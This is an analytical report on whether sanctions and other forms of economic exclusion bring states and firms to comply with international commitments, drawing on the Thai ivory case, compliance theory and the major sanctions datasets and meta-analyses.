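# Does economic exclusion make states and firms keep international commitments?

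## What counts as exclusion, and how would we know that it changed compliance?

No world government enforces the promises states make to one another about borders, tariffs, pollution, weapons and the treatment of their own citizens. Other states and international bodies often try to enforce them by economic means, such as cutting off a violator's credit or suspending its vote in an organisation. In this report, exclusion means the loss or denial of trade, finance, membership, preferences, contracts or supplies because of what a state or firm does. The sender is the party that threatens or imposes exclusion, and the target is the party whose conduct the sender wants to change. Compliance means conduct that meets the commitment or demand, so a new law or signed promise does not count by itself.

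Thailand's ivory market is a small case with unusually good data. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts cross-border trade in wild animals and plants, and a country that breaks its rules can lose all legal trade in the listed species. Scoop's *Market surveys find disturbing increase in Thai ivory market* (2014) reports that TRAFFIC, a group that monitors the wildlife trade, counted 5,865 ivory items on sale in Bangkok in January 2013 and 14,512 in May 2014. The chairman of the convention's governing body then complained of years without real action and threatened a ban (South China Morning Post, *Thailand warned it faces international sanctions over illegal ivory trade*). In January 2015 Thailand passed a law to control the possession and sale of ivory (Scoop, *Thailand's drive against illegal ivory trade*). *In Transition* (Krishnasamy, Milliken and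 Savini, 2016) reports only 283 items in Bangkok's markets by June 2016, 96% below its 2014 peak of 7,421. (That peak is about half the figure in the earlier report, so the two sets of counts can't be treated as one series.) CITES did not impose the ban it had threatened.

### The forms of exclusion

Sanctions are the best-known form of economic exclusion. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello 2025) describes them as coercive measures in which governments withdraw normal trade and financial relations to influence a target's behaviour. A tariff can hurt the same exporters, but it is usually meant to protect an industry or raise revenue. Sanctions may block nearly all trade and finance, as the United Nations measures against Iraq did in the 1990s, or only the bank accounts and travel of a few officials. They may restrict trade, finance or technology. The main technology sanctions are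 export controls, which ban the sale of specified goods or technology to specified buyers or require a licence for it.

International law limits what a wronged state may do by itself. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, describes three options. The state may always do something unfriendly but lawful, such as ending aid it never owed. It may stop keeping its own side of the broken agreement, for example by answering an illegal tariff with a tariff of its own. Or it may take a step that would be illegal without the first breach, such as freezing the violator's assets, provided the step is necessary and proportionate. Replying in kind makes some sense in trade, but not where a treaty protects something shared, because polluting the air in response to pollution only adds to the harm. Yang thinks that in practice only powerful countries can use measures such as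 asset freezes effectively, since the target may retaliate.

Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all rights of membership in an international organisation. Its force depends on what membership is worth. A country that had to leave the World Trade Organization (WTO) would lose valuable trade privileges. Many environmental and human rights treaties, by contrast, mostly impose duties on their members, and Yang points out that expelling a violator releases it from those duties.

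Conditionality makes membership, money or market access depend on meeting stated requirements. The target of a conditional offer does not yet have what is at stake, so the sender has strong leverage until it grants the benefit.

Some treaties, such as CITES and the WTO agreements, include trade restrictions in their own rules. A country that wins a WTO dispute can get permission to withdraw trade concessions from the loser. A blacklist, which is a public list of countries judged deficient, is a related form of exclusion. The list itself may carry no penalty, but governments, banks or carriers then act on it.

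Exclusion can also fall directly on firms. A government or an international lender may refuse a firm's bids for contracts (debarment), a foreign government may deny it components, or a port may turn away its ships. Treaties bind states, but firms often do the polluting, shipping or selling that a treaty covers, and a penalty on the state reaches them only if the state passes it on.

### Four effects that people confuse

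Economic damage is the easiest effect to see and the one newspapers report. Iacoviello cites an estimate that comprehensive sanctions cost a target about 2 percentage points of GDP a year. He distinguishes this damage from political success, and the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy show why. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted its credit and banned sales of military goods but not oil. The Italian economy suffered severely, but Italy continued the conquest and League members gave up enforcement. Sanctions may also hurt firms they don't target. Research he cites on the 2014 American sanctions against Russian companies found that credit also dried up for unlisted Russian firms, which shrank more than the listed ones.

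Compliance requires a change in conduct, which is hard to measure. In March 2015 CITES told its members to suspend commercial trade in listed species with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laos and Nigeria, which had not filed national plans against ivory smuggling. Save the Elephants' *For nations lax about ivory smuggling an easy pass* recounts that Congo filed a plan within three weeks and Laos in September, and that CITES lifted both suspensions. Exclusion worked in those two cases if the aim was to get a plan filed, but a filed plan does not show that less ivory moved.

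Thailand's shop counts are better evidence because they measure selling, but they miss ivory that left the shops. A separate TRAFFIC survey in the summer of 2016, which KSL reported, found at least 2,550 ivory products on 42 Facebook and Instagram sites and groups. Even if all of these had moved there from shops since 2014, the visible total would still have fallen by more than 60%, so a good part of the change looks real, at least in what sellers would show in public. A change in large-scale smuggling is more doubtful. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, could find no convictions connected to Thailand's large ivory seizures, and it regards the legal trade in ivory from domesticated Asian elephants as a loophole.

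A sender may also want to reduce the target's ability to act, whatever the target decides. American restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology are an example. Iacoviello sees little expectation that they will end soon, whatever China does. The sensible test is whether they have left China with less of the technology than it would otherwise have had, rather than whether China has complied. That comparison should count the technology China has built for itself in response.

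Senders also hope that sanctions will deter third parties, but the same sanctions can deter some and lead others to prepare to withstand them. Iacoviello notes that the prospect of League sanctions pushed Germany towards self-sufficiency through the 1930s, and that the sanctions on Russia after 2022 gave China one more reason to promote its own currency and payment systems.

### When a target complies

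For changed conduct, the basic logic fits in one line. A target that weighs its costs will comply when

p × L × (1 − d) > G + R

L is the loss that exclusion would cause, and d is the share of that loss the target can replace by finding other buyers, suppliers or lenders. The target's remaining loss is therefore L × (1 − d). G, the gain from the breach, and R, the political damage from backing down, weigh against complying. Finally, p is the chance that complying decides whether the target is excluded.

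People most often get the last term, p, wrong. It equals *a* − *b*, where *a* is the chance that exclusion is imposed or kept in place if the target defies the sender, and *b* is the chance that this happens if the target complies. The target's expected loss is *a* × L × (1 − d) if it defies and *b* × L × (1 − d) + G + R if it complies. It therefore loses less by complying when p × L × (1 − d) is greater than G + R.

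So p can fall in two ways. The sender may not carry out the threat, which lowers *a*. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto sanctions, for example, and Yang counts only two cases before 1990 in which the Council authorised economic sanctions, against Rhodesia and South Africa. The sender may also keep the penalty in place after the target has given in, which raises *b*. If a sender is certain to punish defiance but has an even chance of continuing to punish after the target complies, p is one half. If exclusion looks permanent, p is close to zero, and even a ruinous L gives the target little reason to comply and a strong reason to look for substitutes.

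Iacoviello's framework has three parts that match these terms fairly well: the cost to the target, its belief that compliance will bring relief, and its chances of substitution. He also includes the sender's costs, which affect *a* in the formula because a sender that loses a lot of trade through its own sanctions is less likely to impose them or keep them up. When a sender tightens sanctions slowly, the target has years to raise *d* and may also conclude that the sender lacks resolve. Both happened when the League imposed sanctions on Italy.

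The formula treats a government as a single decision-maker, although the people who lose their jobs through exclusion seldom make the decisions. It also leaves out that R can grow during the dispute. Mussolini's government asked citizens to give their gold wedding rings to the state, and a leader who has done that will find it harder to tell them that the war was a mistake. More seriously, the formula assumes that the target knows what counts as compliance and can deliver it.

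### Do penalties have much to do with compliance?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that this assumption often fails. They conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed, as a working assumption, that states tend to comply, and gave three reasons. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them. Officials follow rules because that is what bureaucracies do, and because recalculating the costs and benefits each time takes effort. States, like people, also feel some obligation to obey the law.

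On this view, most breaches happen because treaty language is unclear, states lack the capacity to comply, or large social and economic changes take time, rather than because states decide to cheat. The treaty on anti-ballistic missile systems, for example, allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was arguable whether that counted as the edge. Capacity matters because a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, regulations and people to enforce them. Bigger penalties do little about any of these causes. Chayes and Chayes called sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and Yang quotes a later book in which they dismissed the effort to write them into treaties as largely a waste of time. Their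 followers, the managerial school, prefer clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestra's rehearsals by three quarters. She hears about as few mistakes at its concerts as at those in a rival district that made no such cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestra may now be playing easier music. Downs and colleagues argue that states likewise avoid treaties they would break, so high compliance without penalties may only mean that the commitments are shallow. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

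They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5% cut needs only two periods of punishment, while even endless punishment can't support a cut deeper than about 37%. These figures come from the model's assumptions and don't describe any actual treaty, but the general result, that deeper commitments need heavier penalties, is the core of what is now called the enforcement school.

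Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, gives evidence for the claim about shallowness. He found that several European countries met their 1985 promise to cut sulphur emissions almost as soon as they had signed it, because they were already cleaning up their cities' air. He also found that the flagrant violators of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, changed course only in response to large compensation payments and threats of trade sanctions. These violators were Russia and a few others, and both the payments and the threats came from outside the treaty's own procedure for dealing with breaches.

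The oil tanker case is the most instructive because both schools claim it. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. The 1978 rules required special ballast tanks instead, and nearly every owner installed them. A managerialist can say that owners complied because the new rule was easier to check. Downs and colleagues answer that checking mattered because a ship without the right certificate could now be barred from ports or detained in one, and detention cost its owner some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Easier inspection and the threat of exclusion were introduced together, so we cannot tell from this case how much each changed compliance. The case does suggest that they work better together than either would alone.

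Downs and colleagues offer their cases as counterexamples, without claiming that they are typical. They accept that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all penalties and dispute procedures together. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain, because these cut weapons deeply with no provision for enforcement. They suggest that the agreements were less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that built the weapons was gone. That may be right, but it shows how much their argument depends on a guess about what states would have done without the agreements.

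The two schools mostly explain different breaches. The managerial account fits better when a state gains little by cheating or cannot do what it promised, while the penalty matters when a state could comply but would rather not. Thailand's breach had elements of both. The demands in TRAFFIC's *Thailand must address illegal ivory trade or could face sanctions* included new laws and registers of ivory and its traders, which a country has to put in place before it can control the trade. But CITES's chairman had complained of years of inaction, and the law came within months of his threat.

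### Selection

The orchestra's easy programme is an example of selection, the distortion that arises because the cases where we observe exclusion differ from those where nobody needed or tried it. Selection makes compliance with treaties look easier than it is, but in studies of sanctions it can make compliance look harder than it is.

In an invented example, a sender threatens 100 targets with exclusion, and 40 yield at once. It imposes exclusion on the other 60, and 15 of them then yield. A researcher who studies only imposed exclusion finds 15 successes in 60 cases, or 25%. One who also counts the threat stage, the period between the threat and the sender acting on it, finds 55 successes in 100, or 55%. The first rate is lower because it leaves out the targets that yielded to the threat and covers only those that were stubborn, doubted the threat or had good substitutes. Real figures differ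 in the same direction, since Iacoviello puts success above 50% once threats are counted too.

Even the 55% rate doesn't measure the effect of exclusion, because some targets might have changed course anyway. If 30 of those 100 targets would have done so because of an election or a military defeat, the threats and penalties together account for 25 cases. Senders also choose whom to threaten, and if they pick targets they expect to give way, the rate will overstate the effect. But the rate also leaves out states that never broke the rule because they foresaw the consequences. Those states appear in neither count, and exclusion may have most of its effect on them.

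The ivory cases fit this pattern. A list of suspensions that CITES imposed in 2015 includes Congo, Laos and Nigeria but not Thailand, where the measured change in conduct was large. Crediting that change to the threat of suspension would require a count of ivory sales from before the threat, which TRAFFIC has, and a similar market whose government broke the same rules but was not threatened. Such a market is much harder to find.

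## How often do sanctions make a state change its policy?

Thailand passed its ivory law after one threat, but one case can't show how often exclusion works. Researchers have collected hundreds of cases of economic sanctions, and the success rates they publish range from about 5% to 56%. Most of that spread comes from what they count as success and which cases they leave out, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

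### The Hufbauer scale

Two former American Treasury officials, Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, began the first large collection of sanctions cases in 1982, helped by Kimberly Elliott. The usual view at the time was that sanctions never work. The third edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threats against Ecuador after a coup in 2000.

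They give each case two marks from 1 to 4. The first is for the outcome: 1 if the sender's policy failed, 2 if the result was unclear, 3 if the sender got part of what it wanted and 4 if it got most or all of it. The second is for what the sanctions contributed: 1 if they made matters worse, 2 if they did little, 3 if they helped substantially and 4 if they were decisive. They multiply the two marks and count 9 or more as a success. A total victory to which sanctions contributed little scores only 4 × 2 = 8, so a case needs at least a 3 on both marks. The bar is deliberately modest because total victory is rare in diplomacy, as an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound explains.

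The sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme show how the same case can count as a success or a failure depending on how it is scored. The team's data stop in 2000, so the scores here are only an illustration. In 2010 the European Union joined the United States in much tighter trade and financial sanctions. Iran negotiated, and an agreement that took effect in 2016 met many of the senders' aims for the nuclear programme, according to Early and Cilizoglu (2020) in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, a collection of essays by sanctions researchers. That suggests a 3 for the outcome. If the sanctions helped substantially, they also earn a 3 for contribution, and the product of 9 makes the case a success. A coder who thinks that a change of president in Iran mattered more would give the sanctions a 2 for contribution, and the product of 6 makes the case a failure. Over the years the senders had also wanted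 Iran to stop supporting terrorism, respect human rights and even change its regime. Judged on those aims, the outcome would earn only a 1 or a 2, and the product could not reach 9 whatever the score for contribution. The date of scoring matters too, since the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions.

The overall success rate in the Hufbauer data has changed little between editions. It was 38% in 1985, or 39 successes in 103 cases (Early and Cilizoglu print 36%, apparently a slip), and 34% in both later editions, so a third is the right figure. *Economic Sanctions*, a 2024 review of the field by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, gives the second edition's success rate as around a quarter. They don't explain the figure, and it doesn't match the overall rate in any edition. They say a later and fuller data set confirmed it, and the strictest count from that data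 set is 27%, so they most likely attributed the later result to the earlier book. Clifton Morgan, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the essay in Early and Cilizoglu that gives 34%.

### Pape's recount

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the second edition and accepted only 5 successes in 115 cases, where the Hufbauer team had claimed 40, as Early and Cilizoglu report. That is a little over 4%, which people usually round up to 5%. Pape held that military force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of those 40 cases. He found no evidence that the target had made the concession in another 8. He thought 6 more fell outside his definition of sanctions and 3 were impossible to judge.

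Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had redefined sanctions and changed the standard for success. She was right about the standard. The Hufbauer team had asked whether sanctions contributed substantially to an outcome, possibly alongside troops, aid or diplomacy. Pape counted a success only if the target gave way and nothing explained this better than the sanctions. A government choosing among policies may reasonably care more about the Hufbauer team's question, because it seldom uses sanctions alone.

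For international commitments, though, Pape was right to set aside cases settled by force. A treaty body that suspends a member's trade usually has no army behind it, so those cases are poor evidence of what the suspension could do. His treatment of force also accounts for about half of the disagreement. If the 18 cases he attributed to force were counted as successes, his total would be 23 in 115, or 20%. The dispute over the 8 cases in which he found no concession is about what the target did, and only the history of each case can settle that.

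### What threats add

Neither count adequately covers threats that worked, because the Hufbauer collection consists mostly of sanctions that senders imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) set out to fill this gap in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, which describes 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened them in the other 567. Of all the cases, 48% are disputes purely about trade, whereas the Hufbauer team collected sanctions with foreign policy goals.

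The researchers included only explicit threats against a state whose conduct was actually in dispute. American law provides for sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists, and if they had treated such laws as threats against everybody, nearly every country in the world would have counted as complying. If the news did not mention a threat for a year after it was made, they treated the case as over.

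They give three definitions of success and two ways of handling the 388 cases that were still running or whose outcome they could not establish:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
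| Coders thought the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The third definition is based on the scores coders gave each side's outcome. Two coders often gave the same case quite different scores, but they nearly always agreed on which side had done better, so Morgan and colleagues use only which side scored higher.

Both the 27% and the 56% include threats, so counting threats doesn't explain the difference between them. Felbermayr and colleagues, however, cite an earlier version of these data for the common claim that targets change their policies in over half of cases once threats are counted. The rate rises from 27% to 56% because the researchers add 192 negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually gave something up too, and then drop the 388 unresolved cases. Both steps have some justification, since a settlement may give a sender most of what it wanted and a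 dispute that is still running hasn't failed yet.

Of the 576 successes in the broader sense, 314 came after the sender had imposed sanctions and 262 came at the threat stage. Imposed sanctions therefore succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37%. Including the cases that ended with a threat raises the success rate to 41%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the argument about selection. As a rough estimate, threats themselves brought a concession or settlement between 19% and 46% of the time, depending on how many of the 845 imposed cases had begun with a threat.

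Private threats may work more often, and so may the mere expectation of sanctions, which news archives cannot capture. Felbermayr and colleagues think this is the main reason governments keep using sanctions even though they fail so often. Sanctions usually do the sender little harm, so even a 30% chance of success can justify them, and punishing a stubborn target makes the next threat easier to believe.

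### What senders announce

The largest collection of sanctions cases is now the Global Sanctions Data Base. Felbermayr and colleagues use its fourth release, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and sorts them by the senders' declared aims. Many cases have several aims and are counted under each. Human rights is the most common aim (455 cases), followed by promoting democracy (400), changing a specific policy (305) and ending a war (283). Destabilising a regime was a declared aim in only 95 cases.

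About 40% of the human rights cases ended in total or partial success, about 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure. Senders still had sanctions in place in the remaining 40% or so. Leaving out these unfinished cases, as Morgan and colleagues did to get 56%, raises the success rate for human rights to about two thirds, or three quarters if settlements count as successes. These higher rates are unreliable because they exclude the targets that have held out longest.

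A more basic weakness is that the outcomes come from public documents and the senders' own announcements. A government that wants to end costly or embarrassing sanctions has good reason to say they worked. It may also have lowered its aims over time, which is why Felbermayr and colleagues warn against trusting declarations that end sanctions after many years. CITES could have claimed two successes by this standard when Congo and Laos filed their ivory plans, regardless of whether smuggling had fallen. Two senders can also judge the same result differently. China could regard new talks with North Korea as a success for United Nations sanctions, while the United States would want evidence that North Korea was giving up its nuclear weapons, according to one of the essays in Early and Cilizoglu.

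Some evidence suggests that the human rights figures are too high. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a study by Caetano and two co-authors, who used the same database to estimate how likely sanctions are to end because the target complies or because the sender gives up. Senders were more likely to give up when the sanctions were about human rights. The study doesn't prove that any particular announcement was false, but it suggests that 40% is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

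The older collections have a milder form of the same problem. Van Bergeijk (2019), in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?*, points out that they too rest on the judgements of scholars and policymakers, and that researchers often change their coding when updating the data, so even similar sets of cases can give different results. The reporting is sometimes inexact too. Two essays in Early and Cilizoglu cite the same research project, but one puts the success rate of United Nations sanctions on selected people and sectors at 27% and the other at 19%.

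### Which demands succeed

Despite these problems, the collections agree fairly well that small demands succeed more often than large ones. The Hufbauer cases suggest that sanctions are better at freeing a political prisoner or settling a trade or environmental dispute than at replacing a government or weakening an army. Felbermayr and colleagues likewise find that sanctions over human rights do better than those over regime change or territory. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, attempts to destabilise a regime frequently fail, and sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one.

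The pattern makes sense given what the target stands to lose. A ruler can free a prisoner and stay in power, but no offer to lift sanctions will make up for losing power. Wars are nearly as hard to stop, because by the time sanctions are imposed, the leader has already accepted much greater losses. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect sanctions to force it out within a year, but the United States and its allies went to war instead. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars agreed that sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave.

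Among aims unrelated to security, "changing a specific policy" has the highest failure rate in the Global Sanctions Data Base. The label probably makes these demands sound more modest than many of them are, since it can cover anything from a tariff to the whole of a country's foreign policy. The cases are also older than the human rights cases, which are mostly recent. Policy change was the aim of over 60% of sanctions in the 1950s but less than 10% by the 2020s. Older cases have had time to fail, while 95% of the sanctions that began in the 2020s were still in force at the last count.

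In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, Djankov and Su (2024) judge sanctions by conditions in the target country rather than by the senders' announcements. For sanctions from 1993 to 2022, they match each aim with an outside measure, such as deaths in armed conflict for ending wars and an index of civil liberties for human rights. They scale every measure from 0 to 1, with higher values being better. They then compare countries with and without the relevant sanctions, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries in a given year.

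Djankov and Su conclude that sanctions are not associated with better conduct, whether one country imposes them or many. Civil liberties were about 0.06 lower where human rights sanctions applied, and the measures for ending wars, preventing wars and promoting democracy were also lower. There was no clear difference for terrorism, territorial conflict or policy change. In their abstract, Djankov and Su report a significant deterrent effect on war and terrorism, but their own tables contradict this. The error may have arisen because they reversed the scale for deaths, so that a negative figure means more deaths.

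But the tables don't show that sanctions made things worse either. Governments impose sanctions on countries where conditions are bad or deteriorating, so the comparison includes that deterioration along with any effect of the sanctions. Djankov and Su also describe their measures of conduct as lagged. If that means values from before the sanctions, as it normally would, the tables show only which countries attract sanctions. Some of the measures also fit the sanctions' aims badly. A general rating of a country's regulation can't show whether the country dropped the one policy that a sender objected to. For sanctions meant to destabilise a regime, the measure is political stability, which was 0.25 lower in the sanctioned countries. Djankov and Su count this as a failure, although those senders wanted lower stability.

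### Did the sanctions cause the change?

None of these rates measures how often sanctions caused a change in policy. According to one essay in Early and Cilizoglu, the 39 successes in the first Hufbauer edition are probably 39 more than senders would have achieved by doing nothing. That would mean none of the targets would have changed policy anyway, which is hard to believe of so many governments over seven decades. The Hufbauer team does at least assess how much the sanctions contributed, but that assessment depends on an expert's opinion of what would have happened without them.

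Economists usually handle such problems by finding something that makes sanctions more likely but doesn't otherwise affect what the target does, then using only the variation in sanctions that comes from it. Felbermayr and colleagues list a few attempts, including one based on how aggressive senders are in general and another based on how far away the target is and how it votes. They complain that much of the literature has ignored the problem. Most of the attempts they list are about economic damage, such as lost growth. Compliance is harder to study this way because the demand differs in every case.

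Van Bergeijk prefers to study one target at a time, following its economy and politics year by year, and to compare the results once there are enough such studies. This approach would not produce a single success rate, but that may not matter much. It also would not settle what the target would have done without sanctions, though a detailed record gives researchers more evidence than a single code for success or failure. Governments could help by keeping better records. In *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, Sabatini and Isard (July 2025) still urged them to develop a measure of whether their sanctions meet their aims.

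### Demands and commitments

Morgan and colleagues define a sanction as any restriction that a sender uses to make a target change its policies, whether or not the target ever agreed to change them. Of the 186 cases in their data for 2000 to 2005 that were not about trade, 71 were American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court. The United States had not joined, and it wanted these countries to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. A target that signed would count as a success in the data, even though it had limited its cooperation with a court it had formally joined.

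Most sanctions are also imposed by a single government or bloc. Sabatini and Isard count 596 active programmes at the end of 2023, of which the United States led 47% and the United Nations 6%. Some national sanctions respond to treaty breaches, but the datasets don't separate these from the rest. The Global Sanctions Data Base deliberately excludes the clearest examples of enforcement, the trade penalties that the WTO authorises after a ruling. Morgan and colleagues include these penalties but give no separate success rate for them.

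Sanctions may work better when they enforce a formal commitment. Felbermayr and colleagues report that threats work better when the demand is clear and precise, and a good treaty specifies in advance what its members must do. Treaties can also bring many senders together. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions with several senders succeeded 51% of the time by the strict definition, compared with 31% for those with one. Part of that gap may exist because countries unite more easily against a weak or friendless target.

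However, these collections include only cases in which a dispute has begun. They leave out members that never break a treaty, whether because they fear exclusion or because the treaty requires little of them.

The size of a demand is probably a better guide to whether sanctions will work than its legal form. Sanctions with modest demands have a fairly encouraging record, which is the relevant one if a treaty body wants a late report or a lower tariff. If it wants a government to give up a weapon or territory that the government considers vital, the closer comparison is with sanctions over wars and regimes, which mostly fail.

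## Does a heavier cost bring more compliance?

The record only weakly supports the idea that heavier costs bring more compliance. Governments usually add sanctions when existing ones fail, on the assumption that a target which withstands a small loss will yield to a bigger one, at least a little. Felbermayr and colleagues call it a puzzle that greater costs to the target do not necessarily raise the chance of success. Part of the explanation is that the cost matters only relative to what the target would give up by complying. Another part is that targets often bear much less of the cost than the sender intended.

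### A threshold set by the stakes

Suppose exclusion would cost a country 4% of its GDP, and the chance that complying decides whether it is excluded (p in the compliance condition) is 0.8. Suppose its government values the breach and avoiding the embarrassment of backing down (G + R) at a combined 2% of GDP. If the country can't replace any of the lost trade, complying saves it an expected 0.8 × 4%, or 3.2% of GDP, which is more than 2%, so it complies. If it can replace half of what it loses, complying saves only 1.6%, and it defies the sender.

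| Loss from exclusion (L) | Share replaced (d) | Saved by complying | Stakes (G + R) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 3.2% | 2% | Complies |
| 4% | 0.5 | 1.6% | 2% | Defies |
| 8% | 0.5 | 3.2% | 2% | Complies |
| 4% | 0 | 3.2% | 15% | Defies |
| 8% | 0 | 6.4% | 15% | Defies |

The sender can offset substitution by doubling the penalty when 2% is at stake, but doubling has no effect when 15% is at stake. Even with no substitutes, the government in the second case would comply only if its loss exceeded 18.75% of GDP.

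Compliance therefore tends to jump once the penalty passes a threshold, rather than rise steadily with the penalty, and the threshold depends on what the target has at stake. Real governments can make the change more gradual by offering part of what the sender wants. The sender can also lower the threshold by asking for less, and may lose less that way than by raising the penalty.

An average over many targets can overstate or understate how much cost matters. Suppose half of a sender's targets have 2% at stake, the other half have 15%, and none has substitutes. Raising the loss from 1% to 4% of GDP takes the success rate from zero to 50%. Raising it from 4% to 16% adds nothing, because 0.8 × 16% is 12.8%, which is still below 15%. A researcher would conclude that cost matters a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the cases came from the lower or the upper range.

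Senders also tend to keep their heaviest sanctions for the gravest disputes, where the target usually has a lot at stake. Heavy sanctions could therefore fail more often than light ones in the historical record, even if a heavier penalty would have made each target more likely to comply. Felbermayr and colleagues report that threats work better when the target expects high costs, so the size of the penalty has some effect.

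### What 37 studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) is the best summary of the statistical work. It collects 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. Each estimate relates the success of sanctions to how much the sender and target traded beforehand, how good their relations were, or how long the sanctions lasted.

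The studies' findings conflict sharply, even among articles in leading journals. The estimates for prior trade range from −10.67 to 3.05, and their simple average is slightly negative.

Demena and van Bergeijk first correct for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily than dull ones. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true effect. If they fall mostly on one side, researchers or journals have probably held back results on the other. Demena and van Bergeijk found modest to substantial bias with this test, and it exaggerated all three effects. They then estimate what a study would find with the features they treat as best practice, such as the Hufbauer team's data and publication in a highly ranked journal.

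In the corrected estimates, sanctions succeed more often against prior trading partners (an effect of 0.111) and states that had good relations with the sanctioner (0.695), and slightly less often the longer they last (−0.012).

The three numbers are in different units, so 0.695 doesn't mean that friendship matters six times as much as trade. If we read 0.695 as a coefficient from a logit model, the most common method in these studies, each step from hostile to neutral to cordial relations roughly doubles the odds of success. One step would raise a one-in-three chance of success to one in two. This reading is approximate because the estimates come from several kinds of model. The trade figure is even harder to interpret because some studies measure the volume of trade and others its share of the total.

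The number of estimates also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because many of the studies analyse the same cases. The Hufbauer cases supply 84% of the estimates for duration, 69% of those for prior relations and just over half of those for trade. The correction's "best practice" is mostly common practice, so if most studies leave out successful threats, the correction can't account for them.

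None of the three effects measures the cost that sanctions impose. Demena and van Bergeijk's method shows that studies which control for cost to the target report different effects for the other variables. Their conclusion lists this cost among the factors that reduce success, but the method doesn't show that. If prior trade helps sanctions succeed partly by making them more costly, controlling for cost should shrink the effect of trade, so the result is compatible with higher costs making sanctions more successful.

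### The cost available and the cost imposed

Prior trade measures the cost a sender could impose, but senders often impose little of it. Felbermayr and colleagues found that about 80% of the sanctions between pairs of countries in 2023 involved no trade restrictions, only measures such as travel bans, frozen assets or arms embargoes. Complete trade bans have covered less than 0.1% of all country pairs since 2003. Senders also exempt some goods for fear of hurting their own economies, which was one reason the League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions on Italy.

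Sanctions can also cost a country more than its trade with the sanctioning country would suggest. In 2011 and 2012, as Iacoviello describes, the United States and the European Union targeted payments to Iran's central bank. This discouraged companies worldwide from dealing with Iran, even in countries that had imposed no sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite evidence that targets are more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions, which would fit the idea that heavier costs bring more compliance.

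Prior trade may also help for reasons other than cost. Countries on good terms trade more, and a sender with a lot of trade to lose may start a dispute only when it expects to win. The effect of 0.111 therefore gives limited support to the idea that senders with more leverage get more compliance. It is not evidence that adding to sanctions already in force will work.

### Why rivals concede least

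The result for prior relations fits what the American political scientist Daniel Drezner called the sanctions paradox in 1999. States impose sanctions most readily on their adversaries, who concede least. Drezner explains this by both sides' expectation of further conflict. A government fears that giving in to a rival will weaken it in the next dispute and lead the rival to ask for more. The state imposing sanctions will accept some loss to weaken a likely opponent.

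This fear adds to R in the compliance condition. In the dispute where an ally has 2% of GDP at stake, the ally gives way once the loss from exclusion passes 2.5%. A rival in the same dispute might expect a concession to cost it another 5% of GDP in later quarrels. Its stakes are then 7%, and it holds out until the loss reaches 8.75%. The rival may also suspect that the sender will find a new reason for sanctions whatever the rival does. If that suspicion lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss has to pass 14%.

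Selection could explain some of this pattern, because governments dislike public fights with their allies and so may sanction them only over small matters. The 0.695 may therefore reflect smaller demands as well as friendship. If Drezner is right, though, an agreement between rivals needs much heavier penalties than the same agreement between allies.

### Russia and trade diversion

Russia had a great deal to lose from exclusion after 2022, but it also had good substitutes for the trade it lost. When it invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their partners cut off much of its trade and finance, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled it. Russia responded largely through trade diversion, which means replacing lost trade by trading with countries that do not take part in the exclusion. China and India took 26% of its crude oil exports in 2021 and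 close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues quote.

These figures measure where the oil went, not how much of the loss Russia recovered. China and India paid less for it than the previous buyers had. If Russia sold a diverted barrel at a hypothetical 20% discount, d for that barrel would be 0.8, and less after the extra shipping costs.

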